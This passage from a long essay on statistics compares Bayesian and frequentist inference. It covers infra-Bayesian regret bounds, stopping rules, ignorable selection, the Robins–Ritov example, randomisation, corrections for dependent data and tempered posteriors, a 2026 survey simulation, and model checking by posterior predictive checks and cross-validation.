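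*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives a simple example of the danger. Suppose an agent chooses each day between an action with no loss and one with a loss of 1, and all its hypotheses treat the weather as i.i.d. Consider the policy "take the second action as long as dry and wet days alternate exactly, and never again after that". Under any of the hypotheses the alternation soon breaks, so the policy loses only about 2 on average and counts as good. If the real weather alternates forever, the agent loses 1 every day. Exponential weights would avoid this failure, because the losses of both actions are known and its bound also holds for alternating weather.

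Infra-Bayesianism, a theory developed mainly by the AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy, is meant to give guarantees when the true environment is not on the agent's list of hypotheses. Its hypotheses are laws, which restrict some features of the environment and assign no probabilities to the rest. A law might require only that the chance of rain each day lies between 20% and 40%. The agent tries to keep its expected loss low in the worst case the law allows. Its regret is the amount by which its worst-case expected loss exceeds that of the best policy.

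An agent can benefit from a law that only partly describes its environment. Suppose it rains on every day whose number is square-free (not divisible by 4, 9, 25 or any other square above 1), and only on those days. No hypothesis with a finite number of states generates this pattern exactly. But under a simple partial law, days whose number is divisible by 4 or 9 are dry, and any other day may be wet or dry. This law limits rain to at most 67% of days, close to the actual 61%.

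Suppose the agent loses 2 on each wet day, and a bad policy makes it lose the needless 1 a day whenever the weather follows the square-free pattern. Under the law, the agent would lose about 2.2 a day in that weather. An agent that never takes the needless loss would lose at most 1.33 a day. The bad policy therefore has high regret under this law, so an agent that has learned the law can't follow that policy, even though the law doesn't fully describe the weather.

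Kosoy has proved that agents can learn some broad classes of laws. These results don't cover traps, such as a first move that leads irreversibly to heaven in one environment and to hell in another. No policy can have low regret in both environments, and infra-Bayesianism isn't meant to solve this problem.

It also has trouble when events turn out better than the agent's laws can explain. In the essay's example, an agent has learned that a hot stove burns its hand, and it expects the worst from everything it has no law for. Then the rain stops and it finds a coin in its pocket. The agent has now had better luck than any of its laws account for in the worst case, so its low regret no longer implies anything about what it will do next, and it may touch the stove. To avoid this, the agent would need laws detailed enough to account for most of the good things that happen. The essay calls the general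 guarantees that people can currently prove "pretty weak", but still an improvement on the classical theory.

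## Whether a Bayesian needs to know how the data were selected

Regret bounds and Bayes' rule both apply to whatever data arrive. But people usually decide which data to collect and when to stop, and their decisions can depend on the results. Frequentists have to account for this because it changes which data sets could have arisen. Bayesians often say they can ignore it.

### Nine heads in twelve tosses

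Someone tosses a coin 12 times and gets 9 heads and 3 tails. A frequentist would usually measure the evidence against a fair coin by the p-value, the probability that a fair coin gives a result at least this extreme. If the plan was to toss 12 times, those results are 9, 10, 11 and 12 heads. They make up 299 of the 4,096 possible sequences, so the p-value is 0.073.

If the plan was to stop at the third tail, the results at least this extreme are those that take 12 or more tosses. This happens when the first 11 tosses contain at most two tails, which has probability 67/2,048, or 0.033. At the common threshold of 0.05, the same 12 tosses are therefore significant under this plan but not under the other.

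For a Bayesian the plan makes no difference. The probability of the result is 220 × θ^9 × (1 − θ)^3 under the first plan and 55 × θ^9 × (1 − θ)^3 under the second. The constants cancel when the Bayesian rescales the posterior to add up to one. With the even prior, the expected value of θ is 10/14, or 0.71, under both plans.

This agreement illustrates the likelihood principle, which states that the likelihood function contains all the information the data hold about a parameter. Two experiments whose likelihoods differ only by a constant factor should then lead to the same conclusions. *The Bayesian Analysis of Complex, High-Dimensional Models* (Ritov, Bickel and colleagues, 2012) points out that anyone who treats the prior strictly as a statement of belief must accept this principle, and with it the irrelevance of stopping rules. The principle is attractive in the coin example because it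 seems odd that two people who watch the same 12 tosses should reach different conclusions just because they had privately planned to stop at different times.

### Stopping at will

Now suppose the experimenter calculates the p-value after every toss, as if the number of tosses had been fixed in advance, and stops as soon as it falls below 0.05. If the coin is fair and there is no limit on the number of tosses, this is certain to happen eventually, because the number of heads will at some point differ from its expected value by more than any given number of standard deviations. The test will then always reject a fair coin, although it is supposed to do so only 5% of the time.

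How well a Bayesian does depends on the prior. Suppose the prior puts half its weight on an exactly fair coin and spreads the rest evenly over θ. The Bayesian then compares the two halves by dividing the probability of the observed tosses under the spread-out half by their probability under a fair coin. If the coin is fair, this ratio never rises on average, so by Ville's inequality the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, whatever the stopping rule. This Bayesian is also harder to convince that the coin is biased. After 9 heads in 12 tosses, the ratio is only 1.43, and the probability that the coin is fair has dropped from 0.50 to 0.41.

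A Bayesian with only the even prior has no such protection. Someone who tosses a fair coin until the 95% credible interval excludes 1/2 will eventually get an interval that misses the true value. But if each coin's θ were drawn from the even prior, 95% of the intervals would contain the true value under any stopping rule, because each posterior gives the correct probabilities for θ given the tosses observed. Exactly fair coins don't affect this average because the even prior gives them probability zero. The Bayesian's error rate is therefore right on average over the prior but can be much too high at particular values, which matters if those values (a treatment with no effect, for instance) are common in practice.

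Ritov (2025), in *From Thomas Bayes to Big Data*, finds it surprising that people recommended Bayesian methods to fix the replication crisis in psychology. He argues that if scientists produce false findings by ignoring the effect of flexible stopping, a method that deliberately ignores it can't solve the problem. This is a good objection to using an even prior without thought, but a weaker one to using a prior that gives real weight to "no effect". The difficulty grows when there are many unknown parameters. Ritov and colleagues report that, for normally distributed data and any given prior, they can construct a stopping rule that makes the Bayesian's estimates substantially biased.

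In a discussion below the blog post *Progress! (on the understanding of the role of randomization in Bayesian inference)*, Andrew Gelman gives two reasons why a Bayesian may still need the stopping rule. Bayesians often check a model by simulating new data from it and comparing them with the real data, and they can't simulate an experiment without knowing when it would end. The rule also matters if the process is changing over time.

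### When a Bayesian can ignore selection

In the 1970s the statistician Donald Rubin worked out when a Bayesian can leave the selection process out of the analysis. The full likelihood has a factor for the data and another for the selection, meaning the probability that exactly these data and no others reached the analyst. Rubin called the selection ignorable under two conditions:

- The probability of the selection that occurred depends only on what the analyst has observed, and not on the missing values.
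- The prior treats the unknown parameters of the selection process as independent of the parameters of interest.

The selection factor is then the same for every value of θ, so it cancels, as the 220 and the 55 do. Stopping at the third tail meets both conditions because the decision to stop depends only on tosses the analyst has seen.

The first condition fails if a seed supplier asks customers to report their results and gets replies from 80% of those whose seed sprouted but only 40% of the others. If θ is 0.54, about 70% of the replies will report a sprout. As replies come in, a Bayesian who ignores the selection will become more and more certain that θ is 0.70.

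The second condition fails if the supplier knows how good each batch is and sends 20 trial seeds from good batches but only 5 from poor ones. The number of seeds in the envelope is then evidence about θ before anyone plants them.

Selection can also matter in less obvious ways. *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters* (2008) quotes Philip Dawid's argument that a posterior is the same whether the quantity of interest "was chosen in advance or selected in the light of the data". It then describes a case by Mandel and Rinott in which selection does matter. In a small version, a neighbour plants three seeds at a time and tells a gardener about a batch only if at least two sprout. The gardener hears about one batch, in which exactly two sprouted.

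If every batch comes from a different sack, and the sacks' values of θ follow the even prior, the gardener can ignore the neighbour's habit. The expected θ for the sack that the reported batch came from is 0.60, as it would be without any selection. But if all the batches come from one sack, the neighbour may have kept quiet about many failures from it, and the expected θ is 0.39. Dawid's argument holds for an analyst who has all the data, but the gardener lacks the batches that the neighbour didn't mention.

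### Surveys in which only the selection is random

Random selection is the surest way to meet Rubin's first condition, because a random draw can't depend on answers nobody has given yet. Survey statisticians can also treat random selection as the only source of randomness, as the pollster did by treating people's opinions as fixed. This is called design-based inference.

Suppose a district has 200 large farms and 800 small ones, and a certain seed is used by 120 of the large farms and 160 of the small ones, or 28% of all farms. A pollster picks each large farm with probability 1/2 and each small one with probability 1/20. She expects to get 100 large farms, 60 of which use the seed, and 40 small farms, 8 of which use it. In such a sample, 68 of the 140 farms, or 49%, would use the seed.

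The Horvitz–Thompson estimator corrects this by dividing each farm's answer by the probability of selecting that farm. Each large farm in the sample counts as 2 farms and each small one as 20, which gives 60 × 2 + 8 × 20 = 280 users out of 1,000. A small farm counts as 20 when the lottery picks it and as none when it doesn't, so on average it counts as one. The estimator is therefore unbiased without any assumption about the farms.

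An unbiased estimate isn't necessarily sensible. The statistician Debabrata Basu imagined a circus owner who wants the total weight of 50 elephants but can weigh only one. His statistician picks Sambo, an elephant of average size, with probability 99/100 and each of the others with probability 1/4,900. The unbiased estimate of the total is then 100/99 of Sambo's weight if Sambo is picked, and 4,900 times Jumbo's weight if Jumbo, the largest, is picked. The owner would do much better to ignore the probabilities and multiply Sambo's weight by 50, but that relies on believing that Sambo is typical.

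Real surveys also rarely achieve purely random sampling. In the comments on *The Anti-Bayesian Moment and Its Passing*, Gelman writes that drawing conclusions beyond the data requires assumptions, except in rare settings such as "perfectly clean random sampling". The epidemiologist Sander Greenland replies that clean random sampling is itself an assumption that people often make and rarely satisfy.

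### A slight bias in a huge sample

Xiao-Li Meng's 2018 analysis of surveys from that decade's most surprising American election, in 2016, gives a measure of the damage. Meng starts from an identity for the error of a sample average:

error = correlation × √((N − n)/n) × standard deviation

Here n is the number of people who respond, out of a population of N. Over that whole population, the standard deviation is of people's answers, and the correlation is between whether they respond and what they would answer. Because this is an identity, it holds however people came to respond. Under simple random sampling the correlation is typically about 1/√N in size, which is less than 0.0001 for 230 million eligible voters.

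By comparing a large survey with the official results, Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 for voting for Donald Trump. This is tiny. If half the electorate supported Trump and 1% of the electorate responded, it would mean response rates of about 0.95% among Trump's supporters and 1.05% among everyone else. But with responses from 2.3 million people, 1% of eligible voters, the identity gives an error of

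0.005 × √99 × 0.5 ≈ 0.025

or 2.5 percentage points. A random sample with a standard error of that size needs only about 400 people.

A Bayesian who treated the 2.3 million responses as a random sample would get a posterior centred 2.5 points from the truth, with a standard deviation of about 0.03 points. If the two response rates stayed in the same ratio, further responses would narrow the posterior without moving it closer to the truth. A frequentist who made the same assumption would get a confidence interval with the same fault.

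The usual remedy is to model the selection as far as possible. Gelman typically assumes simple random sampling within groups, such as people of the same age and education, and weights the groups by their known shares of the population. He says such models are never correct, because non-response isn't random even within the groups, but considers them a useful starting point.

### The Robins–Ritov example

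In the election surveys, nobody knew the selection probabilities. In a 1997 example by James Robins and Ya'acov Ritov, the analyst knows them exactly, but ignoring them can still lead a Bayesian to a poor estimate.

*Robins and Wasserman Respond to a Nobel Prize Winner* (2012) describes a version with 1,000 people and perhaps 100,000 recorded characteristics for each. Each person has an outcome of 0 or 1, and the researcher wants to know the share of the population whose outcome is 1. The outcome is expensive to measure, so the researcher tosses a biased coin for each person and measures the outcome only if the coin lands heads. The researcher has chosen how the probability of heads, π, depends on the person's characteristics, and π is never below some minimum δ.

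The Horvitz–Thompson estimator handles this easily. One divides each measured outcome by that person's π, counts the unmeasured people as zero, and averages over all n people. Hoeffding's inequality then gives an interval with coverage of at least 1 − α, which extends on either side of the estimate by

√(ln(2/α) / (2nδ²))

For 95% coverage and δ = 1/4, this is 0.17 with 1,000 people and 0.017 with 100,000, regardless of the number of characteristics. Robins and Wasserman acknowledge that the simple estimator can be very inefficient and even exceed 1, and they recommend improved versions.

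Each person contributes a factor to the Bayesian's likelihood, π if selected and 1 − π if not, and each measured person also contributes the probability of their outcome given their characteristics. The selection probabilities are known constants, so they cancel when the posterior is normalized. If the prior doesn't depend on them either, the posterior is the same whatever their values.

Ritov and colleagues show what this loses with a construction that one can turn into a simple count. Suppose π is 3/4 for half of 1,600 people and 1/4 for the rest. In one possible population, everyone has a 5/8 chance of outcome 1. In another, each person's chance of outcome 1 equals their π. The expected counts are:

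| Selection probability | People | Measured | Outcome 1, same chance for all | Outcome 1, chance equal to π |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3/4 | 800 | 600 | 375 | 450 |
| 1/4 | 800 | 200 | 125 | 50 |
| Total | 1,600 | 800 | 500 | 500 |

In both populations, 500 of the 800 measured people have outcome 1. Someone who doesn't use π sees no difference between the populations, although the true share with outcome 1 is 5/8 in the first and 1/2 in the second. Dividing by π gives the correct shares, 1,000 out of 1,600 and 800 out of 1,600.

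A Bayesian could estimate the two rows separately, but would need a reason to expect outcomes to vary with π. Ritov and colleagues imagine a university survey in which the statistician wants to know only whether each student is a firstborn child. The statistician forms a prior from the students' characteristics and then learns the selection probabilities, which the university based on its own records. This seems to give the statistician no reason to change the prior.

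That independence amounts to a very strong belief when there are many kinds of people. Suppose there are a million kinds, and the Bayesian gives each kind's chance of outcome 1 an independent uniform prior. Then the Bayesian is almost certain that the average chance among the half-million kinds with high π is very close to the average among the others, because the difference has a standard deviation of about 0.0006. In the second population, the difference is 0.5. Ritov makes the same point about any prior that treats a long list of parameters as exchangeable, and asks whether anyone is really committed to what such priors imply.

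Robins and Ritov proved that no estimator that ignores π can be uniformly consistent. No sample size makes such an estimator reliably close to the truth for every population the model allows. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) gives the reasoning behind their conclusion about Bayesians. A method that obeys the likelihood principle must give the same answer whether or not the analyst knows π. When π is unknown, no method is uniformly consistent, so a method that obeys the principle can't be uniformly consistent when π is known either.

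Uniform consistency is a demanding standard. As *Nonparametric identification is not enough, but randomized controlled trials are* (2021) explains, the proof picks a new, adversarial population for each sample size, with ever finer differences between people. If the number of kinds of people is fixed and finite, the Bayesian's posterior eventually converges to the truth, but only after most of those kinds have appeared in the sample. A link between outcomes and selection is also plausible. *On that example of Robins and Ritov* (2022), a blog post that defends the Bayesian side, points out that a phone survey reaches the old more easily than the young, and the two groups may well have different tastes.

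### The Bayesian replies

Some Bayesians answer that the prior should be smooth, so that similar people have similar chances and the measured people provide information about the rest. Ritov and colleagues agree that the Bayesian estimate beats Horvitz–Thompson when a smooth model with few parameters is correct. Robins and Wasserman reply that with 100,000 characteristics the prior would have to be extremely smooth, which would introduce a large bias. The Bayesian answer therefore depends on an assumption about people that the frequentist doesn't need.

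The essay *The trouble with Bayes (draft)* describes a related problem that occurs even when everyone has the same chance of selection. If 80 of 100 randomly chosen patients survive, most people would put the survival rate near 0.8, but a flexible prior over functions of the patients' characteristics can leave the estimate near 0.5. One can fix this by first drawing an overall average from an even prior and then drawing a function with that average. According to the essay, this fix is persuasive until one asks about subgroups defined by some complicated rule, since each such question seems to require another adjustment.

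Another reply is to let the prior depend on π. Ritov and colleagues build a prior in which a person's chance of outcome 1 depends on 1/π through an unknown parameter, and the resulting estimate closely matches Horvitz–Thompson. But the same posterior yields inconsistent estimates of other quantities, such as the average outcome among people whose π is above some level. So the Bayesian gets the right answer by giving up the idea that a single prior expresses their beliefs and can be used for every question.

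The economist Christopher Sims suggested replacing the original data with the values that the Horvitz–Thompson estimator averages, and modelling those. Robins and Wasserman agree that this works but find it strange for a Bayesian to throw data away. They call such methods "frequentist pursuit" and ask why anyone would use them when the frequentist estimator is available.

*On that example of Robins and Ritov* instead keeps an ordinary prior but uses the posterior differently. The Bayesian simulates new outcomes from the posterior, combines them with the known selection process, and calculates what the average would be in a very large sample. The result is nearly the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, apart from some shrinkage towards the prior. When each group has a single observation, as most observed groups do here, and the prior variance equals the noise variance, this shrinkage halves the estimate.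 The post accepts that one can link parameters to a real population only with information from outside the Bayesian model, and that a non-Bayesian solution is far easier to find.

Saarela, Belzile and Stephens (2016), in *A Bayesian view of doubly robust causal inference*, also use the selection probabilities after computing the posterior, weighting by their inverses when they average over simulated outcomes. They want doubly robust estimates, which are correct if either the outcome model or the selection model is correct. They concede that purely likelihood-based arguments can't provide such estimates.

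The Bayesian with an independent prior draws the right conclusion for someone who is nearly certain that outcomes and selection are unrelated, so none of this shows a mistake in Bayes' rule. But few people who write down such a prior are that certain, and the data can't correct the prior if the analysis leaves π out.

### Why a Bayesian would randomise

A Bayesian with fixed beliefs has no reason to choose at random, as exponential weights does, and the same argument seems to apply to choosing whom to survey or treat. In 2008 Larry Wasserman listed randomised experiments among the greatest contributions of statistics to science, and called it "a serious deficiency" that Bayesian methods don't naturally accommodate them.

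By 2013 Wasserman had moved closer to the Bayesians. He wrote that one can still derive a posterior without randomisation, but that it is "highly sensitive to the prior", much more so than with randomisation. Gelman welcomed this, saying that he and others, following Rubin, had been making the same point. He would only replace "prior" with "model", because the assumptions about how the data arise matter too.

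Suppose the gardener fertilises 20 pots, leaves 20 alone, and finds that the fertilised plants grow 3 cm taller on average. If all the fertilised pots stood in the sun and the others in the shade, the data determine only the combined effect of fertiliser and sun. A gardener who believes that sun adds 1 cm will credit the fertiliser with 2 cm, and one who believes that sun adds 3 cm will credit it with nothing. A thousand more pots arranged the same way wouldn't resolve their disagreement. If the fertilised pots had been chosen at random, about half the pots in each group would have stood in the sun, and both gardeners would have reached nearly the same conclusion.

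The gardener could also have balanced sun and shade without a lottery, but the lottery also tends to balance causes that nobody recorded, such as small differences in the soil. A commenter on Gelman's post objected that making a posterior less sensitive to the prior does not make the prior more correct. That is true, but whether the prior is correct matters less once different priors lead to similar conclusions.

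*Bayesian Causal Inference* (2022) describes a similar division of labour for studies of treatments. The propensity score, which is a subject's probability of receiving the treatment given their characteristics, drops out of the likelihood under the usual assumptions. It is still essential when designing the study, because it helps make the treated and untreated groups comparable, so the conclusions depend less on the outcome model. A Bayesian can therefore need randomisation even when the treatment probabilities don't enter the posterior.

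### A posterior built from the randomisation

A Bayesian can also base the likelihood on the randomization. In *Robust Bayesian Inference of Causal Effects via Randomization Distributions*, Huch, Feinberg and Dempsey (2025) treat the observed outcomes as fixed and only the assignment of treatments as random, much as in a design-based survey.

Suppose the gardener has 10 pots, fertilises 5 chosen by lot, and assumes that fertiliser adds the same amount θ to every plant. The calculation goes as follows:

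1. Choose a statistic, such as the difference between the average heights of the two groups.
2. For a given θ, fill in the height each plant would have had under the other treatment, by adding or subtracting θ.
3. Work out how the statistic would vary over all 252 ways of choosing 5 pots from 10.
4. Use the probability of the observed statistic as the likelihood of θ, and multiply it by the prior.

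No step requires a model of how plant heights vary, and the pots needn't be a sample from any larger population. Continuous measurements create a technical problem because each assignment gives a different value of the statistic. The exact observed value then has probability 1/252 for almost every θ, so the likelihood is flat. Huch and colleagues get round this by using the probability of a value close to the observed one, by using ranks instead of heights, or by approximating the statistic's distribution with a normal curve.

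They tested the three versions in 10,000 simulated experiments with five subjects in each group, drawing the true effect from a normal prior with a standard deviation of 10. The three versions' 95% intervals contained the true effect in 95.9% to 98.0% of the experiments. The figure was 88.2% for an ordinary interval based on the difference in averages, and 89.3% for a Bayesian method that used the usual sampling distribution of that difference. The better coverage came partly from wider intervals, with average lengths of 27 to 31 compared with 24 and 20 for the other two methods. With 200 subjects in each group, the normal version and the other two methods all had coverage of about 95%.

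The Bayesian methods in this test used the same prior that generated the effects, an advantage no one has in practice. Huch and colleagues also say that their method is not fully Bayesian. It uses the actual assignment twice, once to determine which outcomes to hold fixed and again to calculate the statistic, which makes the intervals somewhat too wide in small experiments.

The method also needs a model of the treatment effect, and if that model is wrong, the stated uncertainty can be wrong even in large samples. Huch and colleagues encountered this problem in data from 1,743 people who ordered from a virtual fast-food restaurant. Offering more low-calorie options reduced the average order by 71 kilocalories. But the variance of the orders was about 1.6 times as large in one group as in the other, and none of 20,000 randomisations simulated with a constant effect produced a ratio that large.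 They therefore replaced the constant-effect model with one in which the effect varied from person to person.

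## How both schools rely on independence in practice, and how they check it

An analyst who assigns treatments at random knows where some of the probabilities come from. Most data involve no such randomization, and both schools then usually treat the observations as independent given the parameters, so that each observation contributes one factor to the likelihood. Elaborate Bayesian models do this too. Gelman and Shalizi (2011), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, describe a model of American voting with separate coefficients for every state, but each survey respondent still contributes one factor. Even nonparametric models, which leave the shape of a distribution open, rely on assumptions such as conditional independence, which Gelman and Shalizi call "hard to defend except as approximations".

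### Twenty temperature readings

A gardener wants to know the long-run average temperature of a greenhouse and takes 20 hourly readings. The gardener knows from long experience that single readings have a standard deviation of 2°C. If the readings are independent, their average has a standard deviation of 2/√20, or 0.45°C, and the 95% confidence interval extends 0.88°C on either side of it.

A Bayesian with a flat prior, which favours no value of the true mean over any other, multiplies the same 20 factors. The posterior is a normal curve centred on the observed average, with a standard deviation of 0.45°C, so the 95% credible interval is exactly the same interval.

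But warm hours tend to follow warm hours. Suppose the correlation is 0.5 between neighbouring readings, 0.25 between readings two hours apart, 0.125 at three hours, and so on. The variance of the average is then larger than the independent calculation gives, by a factor of

1 + 2 × [(1 − 1/20) × 0.5 + (1 − 2/20) × 0.5² + … + (1 − 19/20) × 0.5^19] = 2.8

The true standard deviation of the average is 0.75°C, so the interval extends 1.17 standard deviations each way instead of 1.96, and its coverage is 76%.

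More readings make this slightly worse. The factor approaches 3 as the series grows, and coverage falls to 74%. The interval shrinks at the right rate but is always too narrow.

The interval's coverage is 76% at every possible true mean, so it would contain the true mean 76% of the time however the true means of greenhouses are distributed. The figure therefore matters even to a Bayesian who holds that credible intervals needn't guarantee coverage.

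### Correcting the confidence interval

The frequentist can keep the average and estimate its variance differently. An autocorrelation-robust standard error estimates the correlations from the data and puts them into a formula like the one above, with less weight on longer gaps because the estimates there are noisy. A common version that uses gaps of up to three hours weights the correlations by 3/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Even if the gardener knew these three correlations exactly, the factor would be 2.06 instead of 2.8, and coverage would be about 91%.

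The block bootstrap imitates new data sets by reusing the old one. The ordinary bootstrap draws single readings at random with replacement, which destroys their order. The block version works as follows:

1. Cut the series into blocks of, say, five consecutive readings.
2. Draw four blocks at random with replacement and join them into a new series of 20.
3. Calculate the average of the new series.
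4. Repeat this thousands of times, and use the spread of the averages as the standard error.

This preserves the dependence within blocks but loses it between them. Blocks of five would give a factor of at most about 2.2 and coverage of about 92%. With 2,000 readings and blocks of 50, the same loss would be less than 3% of the variance. So these methods work well for long series, in which the dependence fades within a small part of the record.

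Clustered standard errors suit data that come in groups, such as patients in hospitals. The analyst adds up the errors within each group and measures how much the totals vary between groups. This allows any kind of dependence between patients in the same hospital, but it still requires the hospitals to be independent of each other. With four hospitals, the analyst has to estimate the variation from four totals, however many patients there are.

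### Correcting the posterior

The Bayesian can put the dependence into the model. If the gardener includes the correct correlations, the flat-prior interval extends 1.45°C each way, as it would with about seven independent readings, and has 95% coverage. If the correlation is unknown, the gardener can give it a prior and learn it along with the mean. This works as long as the dependence has roughly the assumed form.

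A cruder correction is to raise the likelihood to a power η, the learning rate from exponential weights, before multiplying by the prior. When η is below 1, each observation counts for less, and the result is called a tempered posterior. In the greenhouse example, setting η to 1/2.8, or about 0.36, makes the 20 readings count as about seven and corrects the interval for the mean.

The same exponent can be badly wrong for another question. Suppose a heater runs during every other reading, and the gardener estimates its effect by comparing the average reading in heated hours with the average in the others. Neighbouring hours share much of their error, so the variance of this comparison is 0.36 times what a calculation assuming independence gives. An interval for the heater's effect calculated with η = 0.36 would be 2.8 times as wide as it should be.

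*Calibration-Free Robust Bayesian Inference for Discrete Unnormalized Models* (2026) reports a similar result for a misspecified model of counts. Exponents above the calibrated value led to substantial undercoverage, and the parameter for the interaction between two counts was generally the most sensitive.

The exponent η also has to be chosen. *Fast Calibration of Generalized Posteriors via Dirichlet Reweighting* (2026) chooses it so that credible sets reach their nominal frequentist coverage, using a form of bootstrap because the true distribution is unknown. *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian inference* (2025) instead learns η by Bayes' rule from separate calibration data.

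A sandwich correction can adjust each parameter differently. It uses two quantities, which are easy to work out for the 20 readings (σ is their standard deviation):

- The curvature of the log-likelihood at its peak is 20/σ². A Bayesian with a flat prior gets the posterior variance by inverting this.
- The slope of the log-likelihood at the true mean would vary over repeated data sets. For independent readings its variance would also be 20/σ², but with these correlations it is 2.8 times as large.

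The sandwich puts the variance of the slope between two copies of the inverted curvature:

(σ²/20) × (2.8 × 20/σ²) × (σ²/20) = 2.8 × σ²/20

This is the true variance of the average. With several parameters, the two quantities become matrices, so the correction can widen one interval and narrow another.

In *Location-Scale Calibration for Generalized Posteriors*, Tamano and Tomo (2025) rescale posterior draws so that their spread matches the sandwich. They simulated 200 data sets, each with 100 independent groups of five observations, and tried 20 exponents from 0.01 to 100. The uncorrected 95% intervals contained the true value in 100% of data sets at the smallest exponent and 10.5% at the largest. The corrected intervals contained it in 96.5% to 97.0% of data sets at every exponent.

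The method included a penalty that pulls coefficients towards zero, and "coverage" in these figures meant containing the value to which the penalised estimate converges. That value was 0.82, while the coefficient that generated the data was 2. The corrected intervals were about 0.19 wide, so practically none of them contained 2. The correction fixed the stated uncertainty about the penalised value, but the analyst still had to decide whether that was the value to estimate.

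### Tempering when the noise is wrong

Tempering can also help when the observations are independent but the model is wrong in another way. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) gives a simple example in which a fair coin toss determines how each data point is generated. On heads, x is drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, and y is pure noise. On tails, x and y are both zero. The best prediction of y is zero everywhere, which is what the simplest model on the learner's list predicts. But every model on the list wrongly assumes the same amount of noise at every x.

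As the data accumulated, the posterior moved to more and more complicated models that predicted badly, although the points at zero lie exactly on the right line. A mixture of wiggly curves that all pass near zero gives a narrow forecast there and a wide one elsewhere, which resembles the real noise better than any single model on the list. The mixture therefore has a low log loss even though the curves in it are poor.

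Their remedy, SafeBayes, tries several values of η and scores each by how well it predicts every observation from the earlier ones. One version scores individual curves drawn from the posterior instead of their mixture, so averaging can't make up for bad curves. In an example with polynomials up to degree 50 and 100 data points, it chose an η of about 0.4 and predicted very well. Learning η from the same data by Bayes' rule left the data with far too much influence.

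These experiments used only i.i.d. data, so they don't show that SafeBayes can handle dependence. Grünwald and van Ommen also say that further study is needed to determine whether the problem occurs in real data. Still, the example shows that a Bayesian with a wrong model may not settle on the best available approximation.

### A survey redesign in 2026

Adjusting the width of an interval doesn't help much if its centre is wrong. Tam (2026), in *National Versus Domain*, found this in simulations of a cheaper labour force survey for Australia. The simulated population had two million people in 140 strata, which made up 13 reporting areas. Tam cut the sample by 85%, used a hierarchical model to compensate by sharing information between places, and ran 200 surveys in each of four scenarios.

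The 95% credible intervals had coverage of 93% to 96% for national employment and 87% to 97% for national unemployment. Tam writes that 87% is not significantly different from 95% with 200 surveys, but the 8-point gap is more than five times Tam's standard error of 1.5 points.

Coverage for single areas was much worse. In the scenario with larger differences between areas, the unemployment intervals had average coverage of 56%, and coverage in one area was 2.5%. The intervals almost always covered the true value in areas close to the national average and almost never did in areas far from it. Coverage depended much less on an area's population size than on this distance.

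The cause was shrinkage. The model's estimate for an area is roughly

γ × (the area's own estimate) + (1 − γ) × (the national estimate)

where γ is the variance between areas divided by the sum of that variance and the sampling variance of the area's own estimate. When the model finds little variance between areas, γ is close to zero. Suppose γ is 0.1, the national employment rate is 65% and an area's true rate is 58%. The estimate for that area will then be about 64.3% on average. An interval that extends two points each way will miss the truth in nearly every survey.

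Tam then tried a much weaker prior on the variance, and coverage changed by at most 1.5 points. Tam concludes that the data overwhelm any reasonable prior, but tested only two. A prior concentrated on large differences between areas would have shrunk the estimates less. Sander Greenland has recommended something like this for models with few groups, according to the blog post *Discussion with Sander Greenland on posterior predictive checks* (2014). He would set the variance between groups in advance instead of estimating it, because the data often contain little information about it. Tam's explanation, that the differences between areas are small, also seems incomplete, because the worst unemployment results came from the scenario that doubled those differences.

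A standard frequentist correction to the intervals did not reliably help either. In the scenario with the 56% average, it reduced coverage to 32.5%. Tam points out that a classical method that shares information between areas would have the same difficulty.

The classical method in the study used each stratum's data separately. It failed in a different scenario, where unemployment was very rare and the sampling design left out five strata. Its intervals for national employment had coverage of 0%, because no amount of data from the other 135 strata could correct the omission. The hierarchical model predicted the missing strata from their known characteristics and had coverage of 96% with 15% of the sample. This worked because the simulated strata resembled the model's predictions, but an agency could not check that resemblance for real strata it had not sampled.

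### Checking a model by simulation

A posterior can't show that every hypothesis on the list is bad, so Gelman, Meng and Stern argued in 1996 that any meaningful Bayesian analysis should at least check whether the model gives a reasonable summary of the data. The most common check, as *The Posterior Predictive Null* (2021) describes it, is whether the fitted model would plausibly produce data like those observed.

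An exchangeable learner with the even prior could never notice the pattern in the 20 alternating outcomes, but a posterior predictive check would find it:

1. Choose a feature of the data, such as the number of times the outcome switches between 0 and 1. The record has 19 switches.
2. Draw a value of θ from the posterior.
3. Simulate 20 new outcomes with that θ and count the switches.
4. Repeat this many times, and find how often the simulated count is at least 19.

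Under the model, the expected number of switches is about nine, and the probability of 19, called a posterior predictive p-value, is about 1 in 730,000. If the learner had counted 1s instead of switches, the p-value would have been 0.56 and the model would have looked fine. The check therefore depends on someone suspecting that order matters.

In 1980 George Box proposed a similar check that simulates from the prior instead of the posterior. Donald Rubin's 1984 version used the posterior, which is now more common. This uses the data twice, to fit the model and to test it, so the check can be too lenient. Rubin also recommended examining how Bayesian methods perform over repeated data sets. In what Roderick Little calls "calibrated Bayes", one uses Bayes' rule to draw conclusions within a model and frequentist ideas to develop and test it.

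Simulation can also test whether software computes a posterior correctly. The test draws parameters from the prior, simulates data with them, and checks that the posterior intervals contain the parameters as often as they should. *Approximate posterior recalibration* (Cai, Greengard and colleagues, 2024) extends this method to widen intervals that are too narrow because of approximate computation. But because the simulated data come from the model, the test can't show that the model is wrong about the world. In the greenhouse example, it would simulate independent readings and detect no problem. The software in Tam's study passed all 13 checks of this kind.

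### Cross-validation

Cross-validation tests predictions on real data. The analyst leaves out one or a few observations, fits the model to the rest, predicts what was left out, and repeats this until every observation has been left out. Both schools use it, and it seems to need no model.

Cross-validation needs the left-out cases to resemble the cases the analyst wants to predict, and to have the same relation to the rest of the data. Exchangeability ensures this. In the greenhouse, a single left-out hour can be predicted from the hours on either side. Even when the long-run mean is known, using these neighbours reduces the typical error from 2°C to 1.55°C. Cross-validation would therefore favour a method that follows local fluctuations, but next week's temperature has no neighbours in the data, so the typical error there will be 2°C. Leaving out whole blocks of hours, with a gap on each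 side, gives a more realistic estimate of this error.

A model that predicts well may also not be the simplest true one. *Comments on Limitations of Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation for Model Selection* discusses a preprint's criticism that leaving out one case at a time doesn't favour a simpler true model strongly enough. It replies that this limitation is already known and arises when people use the method for a purpose its developers don't recommend.

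### Frequentist methods that use priors

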